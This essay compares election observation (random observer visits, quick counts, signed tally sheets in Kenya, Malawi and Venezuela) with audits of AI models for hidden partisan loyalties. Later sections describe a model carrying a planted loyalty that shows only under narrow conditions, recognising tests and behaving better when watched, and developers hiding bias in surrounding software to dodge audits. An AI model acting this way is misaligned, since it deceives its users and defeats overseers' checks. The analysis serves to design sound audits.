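Observers from outside the parties rarely have enough people to cover every polling station. They can still reduce fraud at stations they never visit, as long as nobody knows where they will go next, because an official tempted to stuff a ballot box risks a team walking in partway through. But if local party workers can find out where the observers are, they can stuff a box somewhere else. This is an example of displacement, in which misconduct moves to a place, time or form that observers are not watching.

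Ordinary election records can't show which of these happened, because observers, like party agents, don't go to stations at random. Observers often go where they expect trouble, or stay close to their hotels. The best evidence comes from elections in which observers went to stations chosen at random, or nearly so.

### Unannounced visits in Armenia

Armenia's president, Robert Kocharian, stood for re-election in February 2003. ODIHR's observers saw ballot stuffing, vote buying and people voting more than once, and recorded significant irregularities at more than a tenth of the polling stations they visited.

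ODIHR had given each team a list of polling stations. The staff who wrote the lists wanted to cover the whole country without overlaps, and knew almost nothing about how people at each station were likely to vote. The political scientist Susan Hyde treated the assignments as a natural experiment, because they were about as good as random even though nobody had set out to randomise them.

Kocharian averaged 54.2 percent at stations observers did not visit, and 5.9 points less at those they did. His official total was 49.48 percent, just short of the majority he needed to win outright, so the observers may have forced the runoff. In the runoff two weeks later, his share was about 4 points lower at stations observers had visited only in the first round than at stations they never visited. Officials who had received one visit may have expected another. Serious missions keep their routes secret,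 and a team can reach ten to twenty stations in a day. A short visit could therefore make officials careful for much longer than it lasts.

The lists weren't a true random draw. Observers reached 70 percent of stations in the capital, Yerevan, and only 26 percent in the Shirak region. But adjusting for urban areas and for closeness to Nagorno-Karabakh, Kocharian's home region, barely changed the gap. *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* raises a different objection, that the gap might be an indirect effect of the observers' presence and have nothing to do with fraud.

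Hyde's own work in Indonesia gives this objection some support. She helped the Carter Center assign observers at random for the country's 2004 presidential runoff. Few people expected fraud, and the incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, did better where observers went. Hyde thinks officials followed the rules more closely when foreigners were around. So observers can change a result without stopping anyone from cheating. Fraud is still the more likely explanation in Armenia, because observers saw so much of it there.

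### Every 25th polling station in Moscow

*Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections* (Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2012) describes a better-controlled case. Before the December 2011 election, a Russian group called Citizen Observer trained more than 500 volunteers in Moscow. It sorted the polling stations in each district by official number and picked every 25th, starting with the first. That gave 185 stations, and the group found enough people for 156 of them, about 5 percent of the city's ordinary stations.

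The ruling party, United Russia, did 10.8 percentage points worse where the volunteers were present, and turnout was 6.5 points lower, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* (2012). The combination suggests ballot stuffing, since extra ballots for one party raise both figures. *RED*, a paper presenting a dataset of Russian election results, recommends measuring the ruling party's votes as a share of all registered voters, which captures both effects. Enikolopov and his coauthors used this measure and estimated that fraud gave United Russia at least 635,000 votes in Moscow.

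The true figure was probably higher, because observers didn't stop all the fraud in front of them. At 38 of the 156 stations, no volunteer got an official copy of the result, because officials threw them out or the person in charge refused to hand over a signed one. At another 43, they got the copy but reported serious violations. If the remaining 75 stations show how Moscow really voted, the estimate rises to 1.09 million stolen votes. This assumes United Russia was about as popular at those 75 as elsewhere, but some of them may have had honest results because they were in districts that disliked the party.

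Anyone who knew the rule for picking stations could have worked out the whole list. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but a random starting point would have removed the risk.

Moscow may not have been typical. *Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities during the same election. The observers had only small effects on turnout and on United Russia's vote. USAID (2022) evaluated Golos and found little evidence that its observers had prevented ballot stuffing, although United Russia's share was lower at the stations they watched. Observers can deter only people who would lose something by being seen, and many Russian officials may have felt safe.

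### Ghana's vans and buses

*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, by Ichino and Schündeln, tested whether fraud moved to places without observers, which none of the studies above set out to do. The test took place in Ghana in 2008, during the 13-day voter registration period. Registration matters because someone who registers in two places can vote twice. The election authority expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Both main parties drove supporters to the registration centres.

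Ichino and Schündeln worked with the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO), an alliance of Ghanaian civic groups. They randomly chose 13 constituencies to have observers and 26 to have none. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas (subdivisions of a constituency) for observers to visit without warning. This second random choice let them see what happened in unobserved areas close to observed ones.

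Across the experiment, the register grew by an average of 25.7 percent between 2004 and 2008. It grew 3.5 percentage points less in areas with an observer than in other areas of the same constituency. But an area's register grew 2.7 points more for each observed area within 5 kilometres. Party workers seem to have found an observer at one centre and driven on to the next.

Some of the extra registrations do seem to have disappeared altogether. Once the researchers allowed for these movements between neighbours, registration growth was about 4 points lower throughout constituencies with observers, though the evidence for this is weaker. When they ignored the neighbours, they could no longer detect any effect of observers, so a simpler experiment might have led them to conclude that observers made no difference.

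### Fraud in strongholds, threats in close races

In *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016) studied Ghana's 2012 presidential election, using a sample of 2,310 polling stations in 60 constituencies. They randomly assigned each constituency to have CODEO observers at 30, 50 or 80 percent of its sampled stations, then randomly chose which of those stations to observe. If parties were moving their misconduct away from observers, it should have been most common at unobserved stations in constituencies with many observers.

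The researchers' main sign of fraud was turnout. Ghanaians can vote only at the station where they registered, so an observer shouldn't affect turnout unless some of the votes are false. Turnout was 4.5 percentage points lower at stations with an observer, although the estimate is imprecise and the true difference could be close to zero. Turnout was suspiciously high at 8 percent of stations without an observer and 3 percent of those with one. Reports of people harassing voters or officials were also less common where there was an observer, at 5 percent compared with 12 percent. The harassment figures are less reliable because observers reported on their own stations, while the researchers had to ask party agents and officials about the others afterwards.

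Intimidation was the misconduct that most clearly moved to unobserved stations. In constituencies where the two main parties had been within 10 points of each other at the previous election, intimidation at unobserved stations was 24.3 points more common under the middle level of observation than under the lowest, and 9.8 points more common under the highest level than under the lowest. The smaller effect at the highest level is odd, because with more stations observed, the parties would have had more intimidation to move. In party strongholds, intimidation at unobserved stations fell as the number of observers rose.

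Fraud showed the opposite pattern, but only weakly. In strongholds, an unobserved station was 2.4 percentage points more likely to have suspiciously high turnout under the highest level of observation than under the lowest. Asunka and colleagues call these results statistically weak and want more research. Hanson, in *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, calls the displacement in strongholds "very large". *Election Observers and Electoral Fraud*, which seems to be an earlier analysis of the same election, reports that fraud was 75 percent more likely at unobserved stations near observed ones. The fuller paper by Asunka and colleagues doesn't support claims that strong. In competitive constituencies, there was no sign that fraud moved, and turnout at unobserved stations may have fallen.

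The proposed explanation is still plausible. In a stronghold, most voters and officials support the dominant party, so its workers have many stations to choose from and can phone each other to say where the observers are. In a close race, the rival party is watching too, and few stations are safe for cheating. Threatening voters requires much less cooperation from officials than fraud does. Total fraud in strongholds hardly changed as the number of observers rose, and neither did total violence in competitive constituencies, as we would expect if parties were moving both. Over the whole sample, though, there was less fraud and less violence where there were more observers.

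Ghana's observers were also easy to avoid. Nobody outside CODEO knew where they would be until the polls opened, but then each one stayed at a single station all day in an official T-shirt and cap. The Armenian teams kept moving, so party workers couldn't safely assume that a station without observers at noon would still have none at two. But a moving team sees only a small part of the day at each station, and usually sees the count at only one.

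### From the ballot box to the courts

Misconduct can also move to an earlier stage, as it may have done in Ghana, where observers had traditionally focused on election day. The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argued in 2012 that good international observers can make government worse in this way. If leaders can no longer stuff ballot boxes without criticism, they may pack courts and administrative bodies or control the media instead. The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* gives the example of Armenia, whose 2003 vote the OSCE had strongly condemned. These methods do more lasting harm than ballot stuffing because a packed court remains under the leaders' control between elections.

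One objection is that the countries observers visit were already different. After 1989, observers attended 69 percent of elections whose fairness was seriously doubted beforehand, so countries whose courts were getting worse may have been more likely to have observers. Simpser and Donno tried to control for this statistically, but international missions were not assigned to countries at random, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Ghana.

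The Wilson Quarterly (2012) reports that they still value election-day observation, especially in countries with little experience of sophisticated missions, and think it keeps leaders from going back to ballot stuffing. They also suggest a public rating of leaders' democratic records that could follow leaders after they leave office. Missions could also spend more time on courts and the media, as ODIHR's long-term observers already do.

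### Estimating a result from a sample

Observers who want to check the official result as well as deter fraud can run a quick count, also called a parallel vote tabulation. This is an independent estimate of the result, based on tally sheets from a random sample of polling stations. An observer at each sampled station waits for the count and reports the figures to a central office.

The organisers start with the election authority's full list of polling stations. They usually divide it by region and draw stations at random within each one, so that every region is included. They keep the sample secret, because a party that knew which stations were in it could behave well there and cheat everywhere else.

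If we ignore the regions and treat all stations as the same size, the margin of error for a candidate's share is:

1.96 × (s / √n) × √(1 − n/N)

Here n is the number of stations in the sample, N is the number in the country, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the candidate's share varies from station to station. The figure 1.96 gives a margin that contains the true result in about 95 percent of samples.

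If a country has 10,000 stations, the organisers sample 1,000, and the candidate's share typically varies by 20 points between stations, the margin of error is about 1.2 points either way. It would still be about 1.2 points with the same sample in a country with 100,000 stations, so large countries don't need much larger samples.

A thousand stations with 400 voters each contain 400,000 ballots, and a random sample of that many individual ballots would have a margin of error of only 0.15 points. But people who live near each other tend to vote alike, so the 400th ballot from one station adds little new information, and the margin is wider. The difference matters in a close race. Ghana's president avoided a runoff in 2012 with 50.70 percent, and the organisers in the imaginary country would need about 2,400 stations to confirm a majority that small.

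The margin of error covers only random sampling error. If the worst stations refuse to release their results, as some did in Moscow, the estimate will be biased in favor of the cheating side. A quick count also includes any false ballots that were put in the box. It is good at catching changes made after the tally sheet leaves the station. In Russia's presidential election of March 2012, signed copies from 269 stations in St Petersburg, a roughly random 12 percent of the city's total, gave Vladimir Putin 50 percent. The official figure was 65 percent. FREE Policy Briefs attributes the difference to the commissions that added up the stations' results, so observers at those stations could have watched an honest count and missed the change.

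An AI auditor can use the same method to measure open bias. From 1,000 random political conversations, the auditor could estimate how often a model refuses requests from one party's supporters, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But a hidden loyalty that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would not visibly change that estimate. To detect it, the auditor needs to find a single case more than to measure a rate.

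### The chance of finding at least one

If a share p of polling stations has been the scene of tampering, a random visit misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent visits all miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of finding at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If tampering occurs at 4 percent of stations, observers who visit 75 stations at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. This assumes that they recognise tampering at every affected station they visit. If they notice only half the cases, the effective rate is 2 percent and the chance falls to 78 percent.

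Suppose a model's hidden loyalty shows in 1 of every 10,000 relevant conversations. An auditor who runs 1,000 random tests has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance requires 3/p tests, where p is the share of relevant conversations in which the loyalty shows.

A developer's computers can run 30,000 tests quickly, but the auditor also has to recognise a biased answer when one appears. An observer who sees an official pushing a stack of marked ballots into a box knows it is fraud, but a single briefing that leaves out a senator's bad poll looks like an ordinary mistake, and the auditor would need matched controls to show otherwise. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 could matter. A model that has 10 million relevant conversations during a campaign would favour its principal in about 1,000 of them, and the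 person who planted the loyalty would try to make those the important ones.

### Tests that never meet the condition

The larger problem is that p is the rate in the auditor's tests, which may be much lower than the rate in real use. Suppose the loyalty appears only when the model is working inside a government office's software in the last month of a campaign. An auditor who asks questions through a chat window months earlier will never trigger it. In those tests p is zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection however many tests the auditor runs.

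Election observers can face the same problem if they visit only in the morning and officials stuff the boxes at night. But observers know roughly where and when officials can tamper with ballots, so they can arrange to be there. An auditor doesn't know which combination of user, topic, date and software to try. After 30,000 clean tests, the auditor can therefore conclude only that any loyalty probably shows in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations of the kind tested.

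The model may also recognise a test. Evaluators have reported since 2025 that leading models can often tell tests from ordinary use, and some models have behaved better when they wrote in their displayed reasoning that the conversation was probably a test. A model with a hidden loyalty could avoid acting on it whenever it was unsure, so it wouldn't need to identify every test correctly.

Armenian officials who behaved well when ODIHR arrived presumably also recognised that somebody was checking on them. Their good behaviour was still useful, because the votes at that station counted and the observers' presence made the result more honest. When a model behaves well in a test, nobody benefits, because no voter or official was relying on the answer. A test gives the auditor only information, and a model that recognises the test makes that information false.

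Testing could still deter people at the developer from planting a loyalty, if they thought an auditor would find it. But they might respond as Ghana's parties did. They could give the loyalty a narrower activation condition, which would make it harder to find but also less useful to the principal. Or they could put the preference into the software around the model instead, such as the search tool that selects which documents the model reads. An audit of the model alone would then miss it, much as an observer at a polling station would miss a party's control of the courts.

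### Tests without warning

Unannounced visits are the easiest election remedy to copy. Auditors could open ordinary customer accounts under other names and spread their tests over the whole year, including the weeks before an election. The developer would then find it harder to prepare a special version of the model or to pick the auditors' questions out of its records. But the model could still detect a test without the developer's help if the questions look artificial. Customer accounts also give only black-box access, so these tests would have to supplement a deeper inspection.

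Tests drawn from real use handle this problem better. An auditor could take a random sample of real conversations, remove private details and give the opening messages to the model again. The requests would look real because real people wrote them. The method works less well when the model uses other software to carry out a task, because the auditor has to imitate that software and the model may detect the imitation.

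The auditor could go further and read the answers the model originally gave. The model produced them in ordinary use, with no test to recognise, so this is the closest AI counterpart to a quick count. The developer would have to keep complete records and let the auditor draw the sample. Users would have to accept that a stranger might read what they wrote, even without their names. Auditors would probably need security clearances to do this for government offices, which may have the most sensitive conversations and the greatest reason to worry about a loyalty.

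Reading 30,000 conversations chosen at random would be slow, but auditors can concentrate on the conversations most likely to show a problem. Suppose all the loyal answers occur in requests from legislators' offices, which make up 2 percent of relevant conversations. Among those requests, 1 answer in 200 is loyal, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall, so a random sample of 600 has a 95 percent chance of including one. If the auditors guess wrong about where to look, they find nothing. They should therefore keep part of the sample fully random, and use only that part to estimate how common the problem is. A targeted sample can exaggerate it, just as visiting only suspicious polling stations makes fraud look more widespread than it is.

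Rival parties could also each write a private set of tests. If a developer obtained one party's set and trained the model to pass it, the other sets would still be useful. If the model did much better on one party's tests than on similar tests from its rivals, the auditor would have reason to look for a leak.

A party could claim that its secret tests had exposed a model loyal to a rival, and nobody could check. Each party should therefore give a neutral auditor the hash of its test file before testing starts. A party that makes an accusation would then have to show the auditor and the other parties the tests behind it. They could use the hash to confirm that the tests hadn't been changed, then rerun them. Once a party reveals a test, the developer may learn it too, so each accusation would use up part of the set and the party would have to write replacements.

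## Signing the count and keeping copies

After a count, the tally sheet is the main evidence of what happened at that polling station. The officials who keep the original may be people the party agents distrust, so much of the sheet's value comes from the agents' signatures and the copies they take away.

### From the counting table to the national total

Kenya Law's *The Elections (General) Regulations* give a detailed example of a counting procedure. The presiding officer, who runs the polling station, shows each ballot to the agents, announces which candidate it is for and puts it on that candidate's pile. An agent can challenge a ballot that the officer counts, or object when the officer rejects one. The officer has the final say at the polling station but must write "disputed" or "rejection objected to" on the ballot, which makes it easy to find if the dispute goes to court. Agents can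 also request up to two recounts.

In a presidential election, the officer records the result on Form 34A, the tally sheet, and announces it at the polling station before sending it to anyone else. The officer asks each agent to sign the form, gives a copy to every party or candidate, posts another where the public can read it, and puts one in the sealed ballot box. The officer sends provisional figures electronically, and the boxes and forms follow. At the constituency's counting centre, an official adds up the polling stations' figures and records the total on Form 34B. The chair of the national election commission then checks the results against both sets of forms and completes Form 34C, which records the national result.

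By the time the figures leave the polling station, several people who don't trust each other should have copies. If someone changes a number later, any of them can detect it by comparing their copy with the published result.

An agent who refuses or fails to sign must record the reasons. If the agent won't give any, the officer records the refusal. The officer also records which agents were absent. Under the regulations, a refusal or absence "shall not by itself invalidate the results announced".

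Without this rule, a party could tell its agent not to sign and so cancel the result at any polling station where it expected to lose. The written reasons also give a judge something to investigate, such as an agent's claim that the officer kept eleven ballots out of sight, whereas a blank space doesn't show why the agent refused to sign.

The meaning of the signature also matters. Under Kenya's separate rules for choosing party candidates, in Kenya Law's *The Elections (Party Primaries and Party Lists) Regulations*, aspiring candidates or their agents are asked to sign "as acceptance of the process and the result". That seems a mistake, because an agent can honestly confirm that the officer counted 212 votes for a candidate while believing that somebody bribed half of those voters. If signing means accepting both the process and the result, some honest witnesses will refuse to sign.

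### Missing forms in Kenya and correction fluid in Malawi

In August 2017 Kenya's election commission announced that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54 percent to 44, as Mutuma (2021) recounts in *Kenya's annulled presidential election*. According to Nation's *Key points in Supreme Court presidential petition judgement*, the commission's chief executive admitted three days after the declaration that it could not supply Odinga with all the Forms 34A, the polling-station records behind the result.

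Odinga went to the Supreme Court, which ordered the commission to open its computer systems. The commission withheld access to the servers that held the forms, as well as its server logs, which could have shown whether anyone had hacked in. In a passage reproduced in hbriefs' *Raila Amolo Odinga Ors v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission Ors*, the judges reasoned that the commission had to prove it had followed the law because it had custody of the records. They said its refusal left them no option but to accept Odinga's claim that either hackers or the commission's own officials had interfered with the data. On 1 September a majority annulled the election and ordered a new one within 60 days.

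That inference was harsh, because withholding a log doesn't prove that anybody changed a figure, and a complete set of paper forms might have confirmed Kenyatta's victory. Ndungu (2017), dissenting in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, treated the people's will as central to democracy, and if the polling stations had counted honestly, the annulment overrode that will. But if the judges had required Odinga to prove tampering, the commission could have won by withholding the evidence.

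*Raila Amolo Odinga Another Vs IEBC 2 Others* (Ojwang, 2017) summarises an application to the court, which complained that the judges had not explained in their ruling what the commission should do if the totals on the constituency forms didn't match the polling-station forms. An earlier case had treated the constituency result as final. If the commission corrects such a total, the loser may accuse it of tampering, but if it doesn't, it publishes a number it knows to be wrong. The polling-station form should probably prevail, because the agents saw the ballots it records.

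Malawi's presidential election of May 2019 also went to court over its forms. The election authority declared President Peter Mutharika the winner with 38.6 percent to Lazarus Chakwera's 35.4. But officials had used correction fluid to change figures on many of the tally sheets, and some forms lacked signatures. In February 2020 the Constitutional Court found the irregularities so widespread and serious that nobody could rely on the result, and annulled it. Chakwera won the new election that June with about 59 percent. Kenya's rerun had settled much less, because Odinga boycotted it and Kenyatta took 98 percent.

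Correction fluid may cover a tired official's arithmetic mistake rather than fraud, but it hides the original figure, and nobody can tell whether the change came before or after the agents left. Officials could avoid this by crossing out the wrong figure so that it stays legible, writing the new one beside it and asking everyone present to sign the change.

### Venezuela's 24,532 tally sheets

Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024 is the strongest example of agents' copies contradicting an official result. Venezuelans vote on touchscreen machines, each of which prints a slip for the voter to check and put in a box. When voting ends, the poll workers and party agents sign the screen with a finger. The machine then prints the tally sheet, called an *acta*, with their signatures and a QR code containing the results. It also prints a hash and a digital signature, a code that only the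 holder of a secret key should be able to produce. The machine sends the figures to Caracas and prints copies for the agents. At more than half of the machines, officials then open the box and count the paper slips in public.

Shortly after midnight the National Electoral Council (CNE), the country's election authority, announced that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by 51.2 percent to 44.2, with 80 percent of the results in. It called the outcome irreversible, although by its own figures Maduro led by about 700,000 votes with some 2.3 million still uncounted. It published no results by polling station and blamed a cyberattack. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) points out that even with the website down, the CNE could have given the parties the figures on a flash drive.

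The opposition had been collecting its agents' copies. Within days it had posted results and photographs from 24,532 of the 30,026 polling stations, or 81.7 percent. On those forms González had 67.1 percent of the vote and Maduro 30.4.

The published forms were not a random sample, and the opposition could have left out stations where it had lost. The Carter Center therefore worked out the worst case. González was 3,915,001 votes ahead on the published forms, and only 3,576,544 people were registered at the missing stations. If all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 50.2 percent to 47.8.

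This argument works only if the published forms are genuine, and there is good evidence that they are. The Carter Center's team examined original copies and found the official security paper, signatures, hashes and digital signatures. It also compared the typed-up results with the photographs for 100 randomly chosen stations and found no discrepancies. The photographs varied in quality, as one would expect from thousands of people using their own phones. Turnout on the forms was 60 percent, close to the 59 percent the CNE reported, so the dispute was mainly about how people had voted.

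Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Kronick argues in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (2024) that the voters' paper slips and the machines' paper tally sheets all but rule out fabrication by the opposition. Walter Mebane, a University of Michigan specialist in detecting election fraud, found that none of the votes for González may have been fraudulent, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning to Verify Maduro's Loss* (2024).

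A four-member UN Panel of Experts was in the country at the CNE's invitation. In its *Interim Report* (2024), the panel wrote that a small sample of the published forms had all the security features of the originals, but that it had not set out to check the vote totals. *Information Asymmetries Outside Options Election* (2026) lists the panel among those who certified the opposition's archive as valid, which goes further than the panel did. The panel also wrote that it knew of no other contemporary democratic election in which the authorities had announced a winner without releasing detailed results.

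The government called the forms forgeries, and Jorge Rodríguez, who ran Maduro's campaign, made a series of specific allegations about them. Caracas Chronicles' *Debunking Chavista Allegations Against the Opposition's Proof of Electoral Victory* (2024) describes how the fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News compared his allegations with 24,069 of the forms and disputed at least eight of his statements. A much simpler way to prove forgery would have been to publish a tally sheet that contradicted the opposition's version. The CNE had its own copy of every sheet and the ruling party's agents had theirs, but neither published one that did so.

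Instead, Maduro asked the country's Supreme Court to verify the result. Promotional videos showed masked court staff looking through what seemed to be tally sheets. The court published no method and kept the opposition's agents out, then confirmed Maduro's victory on 22 August. The CNE cancelled three audits it had scheduled, including one that would have compared a random sample of machines' memories with the tally sheets, the paper slips and the figures received in Caracas. VOA reported that the foreign minister accused the UN experts of spreading "a series of lies". Manila Bulletin's *UN expert panel sent to Venezuela blasts lack of transparency* reported that the minister also called the Carter Center a tool of American imperialism. Security forces arrested more than 2,000 people. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

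The copies therefore showed who had won but did not put him in office. In Kenya and Malawi, the records reached judges who were willing to rule against a sitting president. Venezuela's opposition had much better records but no court willing to do the same.

The Venezuelan opposition's copies of the tally sheets were convincing because the electoral council (CNE)'s own machines had produced them. The ACE Project, an online encyclopedia of election administration, warns that people in a polarised country may dismiss information from party agents as biased. In Venezuela, nobody had to take the agents' word for the figures, because each sheet carried security features that the opposition would have found very hard to fake.

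### Photographing tally sheets in Afghanistan

The three court cases concern what happens after someone disputes a result. In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015), Michael Callen and James Long describe an experiment that tested whether copies can prevent fraud. They ran it during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, when the law required officials to post the tally sheets at each polling centre.

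Their team planned to photograph the posted sheets at 471 polling centres and compare them with the results the election authority later published. On election day it delivered letters to the managers of about half the centres, chosen at random, telling them that someone would come to photograph the sheets. The other centres got no warning.

Where the managers got the letter, theft of election materials fell by about 60 percent and votes for politically connected candidates by about 25 percent, without anyone having to watch the count all day. The photographs also showed that the published figures often differed from those on the sheets.

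The letter probably worked because officials believed the researchers and feared what might follow. Venezuela's CNE knew that thousands of agents had copies and announced a different result anyway. The experiment also took place in fairly secure areas, and officials elsewhere may have been harder to frighten.

### Do joint signatures raise trust?

Signed copies may also persuade people who never look at them. Mbozi (2024) tested this in *When Do Voters See Fraud?* with 140 people in Malawi and 250 in Kenya. Each person saw three pairs of imaginary tally sheets and picked the more reliable sheet in each pair. The sheets varied at random in six ways: whether the presiding officer, an agent from each of the two main parties, and a non-partisan observer had each signed, and whether either candidate's total had been crossed out and replaced.

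Each kind of signature made people 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to choose a sheet. People preferred a sheet signed by one party's agent to one that no agent had signed, even if that agent came from the rival party. Sheets signed by both parties' agents did best, with a 34-point advantage over sheets signed by neither. Who signed mattered as well as how many. When people rated their worries about misconduct, a sheet signed only by two rival agents did about as well as one signed by an officer, one agent and an observer.

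The experiment has several limits. The respondents came from an online panel and were better educated than most Malawians and Kenyans. Mbozi had also told them that a signature was a useful sign that the signer had taken part in the count, which must have encouraged them to pay attention to signatures. More worryingly, signatures made about as much difference on sheets with altered totals as on clean ones. A signature that reassures people about a crossed-out number is helpful if the signer saw and approved the change, but could mislead them if the change was made after signing.

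*Partisan Poll Watchers and Americans' Perceptions of Electoral Fairness* (Cohen and Sheagley, 2024) reports three survey experiments with national samples in the United States. People thought elections were fairer when poll watchers from both parties were present or when the state employed the watchers, and less fair when only one party had watchers. News stories about poll watchers behaving in bad faith lowered trust among both Republicans and Democrats.

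In *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey tested a related message on about 14,000 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2022 midterms. Half read that both parties oversee elections and that neither can change the outcome alone. The others read general information about the midterms. The message raised the share who fully trusted the results by about 5 percentage points, but it lowered turnout by 1.4 points, mostly among Republicans, according to official voting records. Cao and Athey suggest that some moderate Republicans felt less threatened by the Democrats, or more confident of winning, and so saw less need to vote.

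The increase in trust is less certain than it looks, because about 12 percent of the people who got the message quit the survey, compared with under 1 percent of the others. If the most suspicious people quit, those who remained would look more trusting even if the message had changed nobody's mind. Cao and Athey recalculated the result under extreme assumptions about who had quit and still found an increase. The message described bipartisan oversight in general and didn't mention signatures.

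However, Lauren Prather, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, says that confidence in American elections falls when voters learn that partisan poll watchers are involved, while non-partisan American monitors raise it (reported in Kennedy 2024, *Elections Q&As for Lawmakers*).

These findings can all be true. An American who hears about "partisan poll watchers" may picture people from the other party, and Cohen and Sheagley also found that watchers from only one side made an election seem less fair. The harm seems to come from one party being present without its rival. In Mbozi's experiment, even a lone rival's signature helped, perhaps because Malawians and Kenyans are more used to seeing agents sign the count. In the United States, a public notice that Democrats and Republicans had inspected an AI model together might therefore raise trust, while news that one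 party had sent inspectors would probably lower it.

None of these surveys tested whether the trust was justified, and Mbozi's respondents would have been just as pleased with a dishonest count if it had four signatures.

### A joint record for an AI audit

Auditors could draw up a similar record when they test an AI model for hidden loyalties. Most parts of the tally sheet have a reasonable counterpart:

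| Election record | Joint audit record |
| --- | --- |
| Name of the polling station | Hash of the weights, with the system prompt and settings |
| Number of ballots issued, spoilt and unused | Numbered list of tests, fixed in advance, with every run accounted for |
| The ballots themselves | Full transcript of every test |
| Votes for each candidate | Each grader's score for each answer |
| Signatures of officials and party agents | Signatures of the developer, the neutral auditor and each party's representative |
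| Written reasons for refusing to sign | Written dissents that name the tests they concern |
| Copy for each agent and one at the door | Copy for each party, with a hash of the record made public at once |

Fixing the list in advance prevents one form of cheating. A model often gives different answers to the same question, so someone who wanted a clean result could run an embarrassing test five times and keep the most harmless answer. Kenyan officers have to write down how many ballots they received, issued and had left over. Auditors should likewise record whether the model answered each test, whether the software failed and whether anyone ran the test again.

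Missing transcripts would do more damage than missing forms did in Venezuela. Take the earlier example in which a model gave improper partisan help in 24 of 400 briefings about politician A and 12 of 400 about politician B. If another 12 transcripts about B had gone missing, all of them could have contained improper help, in which case the model would have treated the two politicians alike. González's evidence could withstand the loss of almost a fifth of his forms because his lead was enormous, whereas evidence of a hidden loyalty may depend on a dozen answers.

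The transcripts have to include everything the model received, such as documents, search results and instructions, as well as its answer and any reasoning it displayed. Election officials can often recount the ballots if they lose a tally sheet, but an auditor may not be able to recreate a lost transcript, even with the same model and settings, because small differences between computers can change the output.

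A developer accused of building in a loyalty might call the evidence a forgery, as Venezuela's government did. Screenshots would be a poor defence, and it would be better if the computer running the model put the developer's digital signature on every transcript as the model produced it, just as the voting machines marked each *acta*. Both sides would inspect that computer beforehand. The computer could sign a hash of the transcript, so the developer wouldn't have to read the questions. A party could then show that an answer was authentic without anyone having to trust the party.

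The scores need protection too. If a grader changes one, the record should still show the old score, the reason for the change and the initials of everyone present, so that nobody has to wonder about the change as Malawi's judges did about the correction fluid. Each party could also choose some transcripts at random and check that the record shows the right scores. When the Carter Center found no errors in 100 polling stations, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 3 percent of stations had any, which was enough for a lead of 37 points. In the example above, 3 percent of 800 scores is 24, which equals the total number of improper answers about A. The parties should therefore recheck every answer that a grader flagged and a random selection of the rest.

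### Refusing to sign an audit

The Kenyan rule on refusals would suit AI audits well. A party that didn't like the result could withhold its signature, but it would have to say why, and the record would still be valid. Its representative might object, for example, that tests 212 to 240 compared a senator who had a fraud conviction with one who didn't. Anyone with the transcripts could then leave out those 29 tests and see whether the result changed.

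Stated reasons also help readers dismiss a bad objection. When the head of Kenya's election commission declared William Ruto president in August 2022, four of the seven commissioners disowned the result. One of their complaints was that the candidates' percentages added up to 100.01%, which can easily happen from rounding to two decimal places. If the four had given no reasons, Kenyans might have imagined something much worse. The Supreme Court upheld Ruto's victory.

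Giving each party a full copy would reveal every party's private tests to its rivals and perhaps to the developer, a problem that elections don't have. The parties could instead receive encrypted copies at the end of the audit, with the neutral auditor holding the key. The auditor would unlock the relevant part if someone made an accusation, and the rest once the tests were out of use. But this makes the auditor a single point of failure. It might be safer to split the key, so that the auditor and any one party could open the record together.

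Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which only the developer's board would get the full report. If the AI system is suspected of hidden loyalty to the chief executive, outsiders should get the full report too.

The developer would still keep some records itself, such as logs of which computers ran the model and when. The Kenyan court's approach seems right for these records. A developer that promised to preserve the logs and then refuses to produce them should have to prove that the audit was sound. The auditor shouldn't conclude from the refusal that the model has a hidden loyalty, but shouldn't issue a clean report either. The developer would have little excuse for withholding logs of the tests, since they needn't reveal how it trained the model.

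Developers might be less inclined to alter the record if they knew in advance that rival parties would hold copies, much as the Afghan letters discouraged officials from stealing tally sheets. This knowledge would do much less to deter someone from planting a loyalty. The Afghan officials had to produce figures that would match a photograph, but a developer can hide a loyalty so that it never appears in any transcript.

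### What the signers would know

A party agent who signs an honest tally sheet has seen the ballots and knows how that polling station voted, and the sheets from all stations add up to the national result. Representatives who sign a transcript know only how the model answered one question on one day. Even thousands of transcripts can't rule out a loyalty that is activated only under conditions the tests didn't include.

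The signed statement should be limited to the test procedure and results. Signers could confirm that they agreed on the tests beforehand, that the model with this hash gave these answers, and that the graders gave these scores. They shouldn't certify that the model is free of hidden loyalties. Opinions on that question belong in a separate statement, where each signer can say how confident they are and why. A party could then confirm that the transcripts were accurate while disagreeing about what they meant.

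Many people would still read the signatures as a guarantee. Mbozi's respondents gave signatures about as much weight even when the totals on the sheet had been altered, and few people would read the small print of an AI audit. The fall in turnout in Cao and Athey's experiment suggests that reassured people may also make less effort themselves. If legislators' aides heard that both parties had signed off on a model, they might stop comparing its advice with other sources, which is one way they could notice a bias the audit missed.

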